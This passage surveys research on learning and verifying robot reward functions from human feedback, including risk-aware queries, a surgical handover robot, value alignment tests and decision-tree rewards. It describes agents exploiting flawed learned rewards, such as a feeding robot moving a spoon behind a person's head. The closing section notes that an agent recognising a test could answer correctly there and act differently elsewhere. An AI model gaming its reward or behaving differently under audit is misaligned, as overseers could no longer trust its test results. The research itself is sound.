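In their 2018 work on risk-aware active inverse reinforcement learning, Brown and colleagues use possible loss to decide what the robot should ask. The robot follows the best policy for the most probable reward, as in the later stopping rule by Trinh and colleagues, but it calculates the value at risk of its policy loss separately for each possible starting state. It asks the person what to do in the state with the highest value at risk, and repeats this until the value for every state is below a chosen threshold. Alternatively, it can act out its policy from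 the highest-risk state and ask the person to mark the good and bad parts.

An earlier method asked for human input wherever the robot was most unsure which action was best. Brown and colleagues compare it with their risk-aware method on a grid where every route from certain states crosses a blue square. The robot may be very unsure about the reward for blue, but learning that reward would hardly change the outcome from those states. The earlier method kept asking there, while the risk-aware method moved on to a state where a wrong choice could make the outcome much worse.

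In random 8-by-8 grids, risk-aware questions reduced the policy loss faster than the earlier method or random questions. When people critiqued trajectories instead, a method that maximised expected information learned more from each question, but it took over 14 minutes to choose one, while the risk-aware method took about a hundredth of a second. The advantage over random critiques was small in these grids, where almost any question was informative, but much larger when only a few starting states revealed anything useful.

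The table-setting task from the vase example gave similar results. The robot generated 50 hypothetical arrangements of the objects and asked for a demonstration in the one where its placement might be furthest from what the person wanted. Over 100 simulated trials, this produced smaller placement errors than choosing arrangements at random. Brown and colleagues then checked the learned rewards on a real robot.

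The rule doesn't account for how much an answer would help. A state can have a high possible loss because the person's answer there would settle very little, and the robot might do better to ask elsewhere. The rule also treats all questions as equally burdensome.

### A surgical robot that hands over control

Thompson, Koe and colleagues, including Brown and the roboticist Alan Kuntz, built a robot that asks a person to take over when it is likely to fail (*Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, 2025). They point out that a false alarm can also cause harm, since it may distract a surgeon from another patient.

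The robot has to move a piece of tissue into a given shape, so its uncertainty is about which movement will work, not what the surgeon wants. Thompson and colleagues trained five copies of a neural network, each from a different random initialization, on simulated manipulations of a soft box. At every step, the robot averages the movements the five networks propose and measures how much they differ.

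The amount of disagreement was a poor predictor of failure. The change in disagreement after the first movement was a much better one, because disagreement usually fell sharply when the robot was going to succeed. The researchers used 30 trials to choose how large a fall to require, then ran 40 more on chicken and beef tissue.

The robot alone succeeded in 19 of 40 trials (47.5%). When it could ask for help based on disagreement about position, the success rate rose to 95%. It caught 19 of the 21 failures and raised 4 false alarms. Also using disagreement about rotation left one failure undetected but caused 9 false alarms in the 19 trials where the robot needed no help.

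The success rate rose because people took over some trials, not because the robot manipulated objects better. With the position rule, a person took over in 23 trials and the robot finished 15 successfully by itself. The rule was useful because it usually handed over the trials in which the robot needed help. The thresholds for chicken also worked for beef without adjustment, but they were less reliable on a new task with two arms. In ten trials of that task, the position rule asked for help seven times, although the robot needed it only once. The rotation rule asked only that one time.

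### Which feedback to ask for

A learner also has to decide what kind of feedback to request. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, July 2026), from Brown's laboratory, compares demonstrations, pairwise comparisons, corrections and emergency stops by how much each shrinks the feasible reward set.

With five pieces of feedback in a small grid, demonstrations left the smallest set and emergency stops the largest. A demonstration supplies many inequalities at once, while a comparison supplies only one. Demonstrations still left the smallest set at every budget up to 20 pieces of feedback, although comparisons left one nearly as small by 15.

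With unlimited feedback, comparisons leave the smallest set. Demonstrations only establish that the best trajectories beat others from the same starting point. Comparisons can establish this too, but they can also rank two mediocre trajectories or two that start in different places, so they provide every inequality that demonstrations do and more. Similar arguments apply to corrections, which compare trajectories from the same start, and emergency stops, which compare continuing a trajectory with halting it. The advantage is strict only if at least one of the extra comparisons adds something new, which Larian and colleagues have to assume.

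### Why one environment may not be enough

Unlimited feedback can still leave the reward ambiguous if it all comes from one environment. Suppose a robot's reward depends on the length of its route and the number of wet tiles it crosses, with true weights of −1 and −2. In one building, every route crosses exactly one wet tile, so the penalty for wet tiles is the same for every route and cancels out of every comparison. Weights of −1 and +5 would rank the routes in the same order as the true weights, so the robot could not learn from any amount of feedback there that the person dislikes wet tiles.

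In a second building, the robot can take a route of length 3 with one wet tile or a dry route of length 4. The person prefers the dry route because it scores −4 under the true weights, while the wet route scores −5. The robot takes the wet route because its mistaken weights give that route +2 and the dry one −4.

The proof by Larian and colleagues generalises this example. They collect all the feature differences between trajectories possible in the first environment. If the second environment allows a difference in some new direction, they take the part of that direction that is perpendicular to all the differences in the first. Adding any amount of this part to the true weights changes no comparison in the first environment, but adding enough reverses at least one preference in the second. Tests of a learned reward can miss the same kind of error if they all take place in one environment.

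They also sampled 200 small grid layouts and found that the feasible set varied widely between them. Those sets came only from optimal demonstrations, so they show how much ambiguity demonstrations leave, not how much would remain after every kind of feedback.

Their teaching algorithm therefore chooses environments first. It lists every inequality that feedback in the training environments could provide, then repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most new ones. It then selects individual pieces of feedback within the chosen environments in the same way.

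Larian and colleagues tested the algorithm in a simple grid and in a grid with lava to avoid. They ran each test with 10 random seeds, using 50 environments, 10 of which were held out from teaching. In the simple grid, the learned reward produced no loss in the held-out environments with any type of feedback. In the lava grid, average losses were close to zero, though emergency stops left noticeable losses in one set of environments that the paper maps in detail. Choosing the same amount of feedback at random gave higher losses in both grids and covered only a small fraction of the possible inequalities. The algorithm also used slightly fewer environments, for example 4.3 instead of 5.2 when teaching the simple grid by demonstration.

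All of this assumes an expert teacher who knows the true reward, understands every training environment and never makes a mistake. A robot could not use the algorithm to choose its own questions, because the algorithm requires the answers in advance. The ranking of feedback types may also change when real people give the feedback. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons can be more informative than demonstrations when people make many errors. Larian and colleagues leave noisy feedback to future work.

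## Testing whether a learned objective matches the human's

Developers usually test a reward function learned from preferences by measuring how well it predicts comparisons held out of training. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that a reward can do well on this test and still lead to terrible behaviour. In one simulated task, a robot had to scratch an itch on a person's arm, and the learned reward predicted 92% of the held-out preferences. The researchers, who included Brown, trained one policy on this learned reward and another on the true reward. The first policy scored higher than the second on the learned reward (17.9 against 12.7) but far lower on the true reward (−68.0 against 248.4). It succeeded in 0.3% of trials, compared with 97% for the second.

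The training algorithm did not cause this result. If it had failed to find a good policy, the learned reward would have given that policy a lower score than the one that really scratched the itch. Human error cannot explain the result either, because the researchers generated the preferences from the true reward. They replaced varying shares of a skilled policy's actions with random ones and compared every pair of the resulting trajectories.

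More data raised success rates in some tasks, but never to the level achieved with the true reward. The table gives the success rates of policies trained on rewards learned from three amounts of data.

| Task | 780 preferences | 7,140 preferences | 52,326 preferences | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 4% | 5% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 6% | 44% | 60% | 99% |
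| Scratching an itch | 0% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 97% |

With the largest dataset, the learned rewards predicted between 93% and 98% of held-out preferences. A simulated running robot, whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, was an exception. With enough data, its learned reward ranked the two policies correctly.

### Why accurate predictions went with bad behaviour

In the reaching task, the true reward depends on the distance to the target and the effort the arm uses. The reward network also received the joints' speeds as input, and faster states happened to have slightly higher rewards in the training data. The network learned a small bonus for speed, which hardly affected its predictions because few trajectories were very fast. An agent optimising the learned reward then folded its arm and spun, collecting the bonus at speeds far outside the training data. Performance improved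 greatly when the researchers removed the features that did not affect the true reward.

That remedy failed in the feeding task, where the misleading feature was relevant to the task. Successful robots nearly always approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth. It gave a higher score to moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head than to feeding the person.

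Tien and colleagues identified several other causes:

- **Noisy preferences.** Simulated users who sometimes chose the worse trajectory caused a sharp drop in policy performance while test accuracy stayed high. In one experiment, fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong.
- **Missing information.** In a separate feeding comparison, success fell from 97% to 4% when the reward network could not observe the food. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it. A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food.
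- **Complicated conditions.** A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right place, has moved far enough since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. The network had all this information but failed to combine it. Adding a single feature that recorded a successful scratch greatly improved performance.

A larger reward network did not reliably help. In each case, optimisation drove the policy into situations that the training data did not cover. The researchers penalised the agent for leaving familiar situations, but it exploited the penalty too and performed even worse.

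In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) argue that learners are especially vulnerable to this confusion when people only choose between two trajectories. They propose also collecting people's reasons for their choices.

### Turning a reward function into a test

Held-out accuracy is an average over whatever behaviour the dataset contains. The "driver's test" that Brown and colleagues propose in *Value Alignment Verification* instead asks whether the robot would act well from every state. They call a robot's policy ε-aligned in an environment if

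V_best(s) − V_robot(s) ≤ ε for every state s

Both values are expected returns under the human's reward, so ε is the largest policy loss the human will accept from any starting point. Alignment is exact when ε = 0. The goal is to find the smallest set of questions that misaligned robots rarely pass and aligned robots rarely fail.

The derivation assumes a rational robot, meaning one that only takes actions that are optimal under its own reward. The tester begins by computing the human's best policy. For each state s, let a be an action that is optimal for the human and b one that is not. Let Φ(s, a) be the expected feature totals if the robot takes a and then follows the human's best policy. The robot's weights w′ must satisfy

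w′·(Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0

If this holds for every such pair of actions, the human's best policy is also optimal under the robot's reward, because no change of action improves it. Every action the human considers a mistake also scores strictly lower under the robot's reward, so a rational robot never takes one.

These inequalities resemble the ones that define the feasible reward set, but they are strict, which excludes a reward of zero for everything. That reward satisfies all the non-strict versions, yet a robot with it might do anything. Passing the test therefore proves exact alignment, but a robot that fails may still be aligned. If two actions are equally good for the human, the robot may strongly prefer one of them and violate an inequality elsewhere without ever acting badly.

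Many of the inequalities are redundant. After deleting duplicates, the tester removes one inequality at a time and uses linear programming to check whether any weights that satisfy the others could violate it. If none could, the inequality is redundant and can stay out. Each check requires another linear program, so testing a large set of preferences is slow. Purbid Bambroo, Brown and Ana Marasović addressed this problem in *ConeCut* (2025), a method for removing redundant preferences at scale.

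### One robot that passes and one that fails

Suppose a person assigns a weight of −1 to each step of a robot's route and −2 to each wet tile. The robot can start from three places, each with two possible routes. The robot's weights are w′ = (−p, −q), where p is its penalty per step and q is its penalty per wet tile.

| Start | Route the person prefers | Other route | Condition on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
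| A | 4 steps, dry | 3 steps, 1 wet tile | q > p |
| B | 3 steps, 1 wet tile | 6 steps, dry | q < 3p |
| C | 5 steps, dry | 4 steps, 2 wet tiles | q > p/2 |

The first two conditions together imply that p is positive. The third then follows from the first, so the tester can drop the third and ask only about A and B.

A robot with penalties of 2 and 5 passes because it picks the same route as the person from every start, even though its reward differs. A robot with penalties of 1 and 4 passes at A but fails at B, where it takes the six-step detour. Under the person's reward, the detour has a total penalty of 6 instead of 5, so the robot fails an exact test but is ε-aligned for any ε of at least 1.

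The first robot's pass applies only to this building, since one environment can leave a reward ambiguous.

### What the tester can ask

The number of questions depends on what the robot can report. Here k is the number of features and d is the largest number of states one action might lead to.

| What the robot reports | Questions needed | Exact test possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Its reward weights | 1 | Yes |
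| Its reward in chosen states | At most k | Yes |
| Its expected future return from chosen states and actions | At most k(d + 1) | Yes |
| Its preference between two trajectories | Enough to imply every inequality | Yes |
| The action it would take in a state | Depends on the method | No |

Asking for rewards or expected returns lets the tester solve for the weights and then check the inequalities directly. Preferences test the inequalities themselves.

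Actions provide weaker evidence because a policy may choose them at random. A policy that makes a mistake 1% of the time in some state would act correctly in all ten of ten tests of that state about 90% of the time. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions can establish that a black-box policy is exactly aligned if the tester assumes nothing about the policy.

They therefore compare three approximate methods of choosing the states in which to test the robot. The first uses critical states, where the best action is much better than the average action. The second adapts an algorithm that Brown and Niekum designed for teaching a reward through a few informative trajectories, and tests which action the robot would take at each step. The third uses the states that produced the non-redundant inequalities. In all three, the robot passes if every action it gives is optimal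 for the human.

### Two questions for infinitely many environments

Brown and colleagues also prove that two questions are enough to verify ε-alignment across every environment with the same states and the same human reward, even if the actions, their effects and the starting points differ. The reward need not be linear. However, the robot must be rational, and the tester must know the human's reward, be able to build any environment, and see the robot's entire policy in each one.

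The proof scales the human's reward so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. In each test environment, the robot can stay where it is forever or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability α and to the worst state otherwise. Suppose a state is worth 0.6 to the human, the discount factor is 0.9, and ε = 1. The allowed error in the state's reward is then ε(1 − 0.9)/2 = 0.05, so the first environment offers a gamble with α = 0.55, which the robot should refuse, and the second offers one with α = 0.65, which it should accept. A robot that makes both choices must have a scaled reward for that state between 0.55 and 0.65.

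Both environments do this for all the intermediate states at once. If every answer is right, the robot's reward is within 0.05 of the human's everywhere, and its policy loses at most 1 in any environment with that discount factor. The allowed error shrinks as the discount factor approaches 1, so the tester has to set the allowed error for the highest discount factor the test should cover.

Each of the two policy queries returns an action for every state, so a problem with a million states would still involve about two million answers, which is not a short test for a real robot. The result shows that checking a reward can take fewer policy queries than learning one, which requires a number that grows with the logarithm of the number of states.

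### Results in grids and simulated driving

In a small grid with a goal, ordinary ground and dangerous water, two preference questions were enough to test whether any rational robot's objective matched the human's. One checked whether the robot preferred reaching the goal to wandering, and the other whether it preferred crossing ground to crossing water.

Brown and colleagues then tested 50 misaligned agents in random grids of different sizes. Tests based on reward weights or preferences caught all of them, as the theory predicts. The teaching-based method occasionally passed a misaligned agent. Asking about the states behind the non-redundant inequalities took fewer questions but produced more of these false positives. Testing at critical states required the most questions, and the number grew with the grid even when the reward became no more complicated. Since all the agents were misaligned,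 this comparison could not measure how often the tests reject aligned ones.

In the driving experiments, the tester estimated the person's reward from their preferences between simulated trajectories, rather than assuming they could write it down. The tester then discarded questions where the trajectories' estimated rewards differed by less than ε. The remaining non-redundant questions formed the test. With simulated people, the best tests were 100% accurate, and one needed only six of the original 100 questions. Collecting more than 50 preferences brought little further improvement.

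However, the researchers counted a reward as aligned if it agreed with the simulated person on all the suitable questions from a pool of more than 1,000. The result therefore shows that a short questionnaire can replace a long one, which is a weaker claim than that it can predict safe driving.

In a pilot study, the researchers answered the questions themselves, and the best test reached 72% accuracy. They had aimed for equal numbers of aligned and misaligned rewards, so guessing would have scored about 50%. They judged alignment by checking whether one optimised trajectory looked reasonable, which they call "unjustified" because it leaves out situations that a reasonable driver rarely reaches. Raising ε at first let more aligned rewards pass the test, but beyond about 1, most of the additional rewards that passed were misaligned.

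Test questions can also be too demanding. A robot needs to know the best action but not how to rank two bad ones, yet many elicited comparisons are between two bad trajectories. When the researchers generated many extra questions from the estimated reward, almost nothing passed the test.

An independent study, *[Re] Value Alignment Verification* (Panigrahi and Patnaik, 2022), supports the grid results. Panigrahi and Patnaik wrote their own implementation and extended the tests to more actions and to rewards that were not linear in the features. They report high accuracy and low rates of both kinds of error with few questions. They worked with gridworlds, so their study does not confirm the much weaker pilot result with real preferences.

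### Reading the reward itself

A developer can build a reward function that people can read instead of questioning an agent. In *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, Kalra and Brown (2023) trained decision trees on preferences. At each branch, the tree calculates a probability of sending the input left or right, and each leaf holds a reward. Because the probabilities change smoothly, the whole tree can learn from comparisons as a neural network does.

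They tried this on CartPole, a task in which a cart must balance a pole without leaving its track. In the training data, the pole nearly always fell long before the cart reached the edge. The learned tree made most of its decisions from the pole's angle and had no clear rule about the cart's position. Agents trained on the tree still scored at least 190 out of 200 from the usual starting point. When these agents started at the edge of the track, they scored below 9, compared with 172 for an agent trained on the true reward. A neural-network reward had the same flaw, but the developer would have had to train an agent to find it.

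The trees also showed problems with the rewards learned for two Atari games. In Breakout, the tree rewarded screens with missing bricks rather than hitting a brick. In Beam Rider, the tree gave no reward when the screen flashed yellow after the player destroyed an enemy, apparently because the screen also flashes when the player loses a life. Agents trained on that reward hid at one side of the screen and never fired.

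Reading a tree still takes judgement, since a developer has to know that the cart's position matters to notice that the tree leaves it out. Deeper trees are harder to follow. In the Atari games, the trees generally did best when they averaged the rewards of all their leaves, which prevents anyone from tracing a reward to a few decisions. Even then, their typical scores were below T-REX's.

### When a robot that passes is still misaligned

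The exact tests assume that the robot optimises its reward perfectly. Agents trained by trial and error rarely do, so an agent could have ideal reward weights and still drive badly. Setting ε above zero allows small errors, but the driving tests use ε only to filter out close questions, which does not limit how much reward an imperfect driver could lose.

The tester's features matter even more. Suppose a robot has the person's weights for steps and wet tiles but also gains 10 for passing through the kitchen. It would still answer both questions in the earlier example correctly. If start B also had a dry, seven-step route through the kitchen, the robot would take it, while the person would still prefer the three-step route. A tester who doesn't record kitchens would see the new route as just a longer version of the six-step detour and drop the question about it as redundant. Brown and colleagues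 point to methods that let robots detect when their features cannot explain a person's input, and argue that a test with imperfect features may still be useful. But those methods help a robot while it is learning from the person, and a finished robot under test may not be learning.

The feeding robot's reward, for example, agreed with almost all ordinary comparisons, so a preference test would need to include a spoon behind the person's head to reveal the problem. The exact test covers every state in a small grid, including those that sensible behaviour never reaches. But in a continuous task like driving, the questions come from a limited set of trajectories and may leave out the dangerous comparison.

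Finally, the robot's answers have to reflect what it would do outside the test. An agent that recognises a test could give the approved response there and act differently elsewhere. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, lists auditing models before deployment among the kinds of oversight that the safety of advanced AI increasingly depends on. An audit based on a model's answers would also have to assume that those answers reflect its behaviour outside the audit. Brown and colleagues studied simulated agents whose policies did not distinguish a test from ordinary operation. The two-environment test would be especially easy to recognise, since few real situations offer only a choice between staying put forever and gambling on the best or worst possible state.
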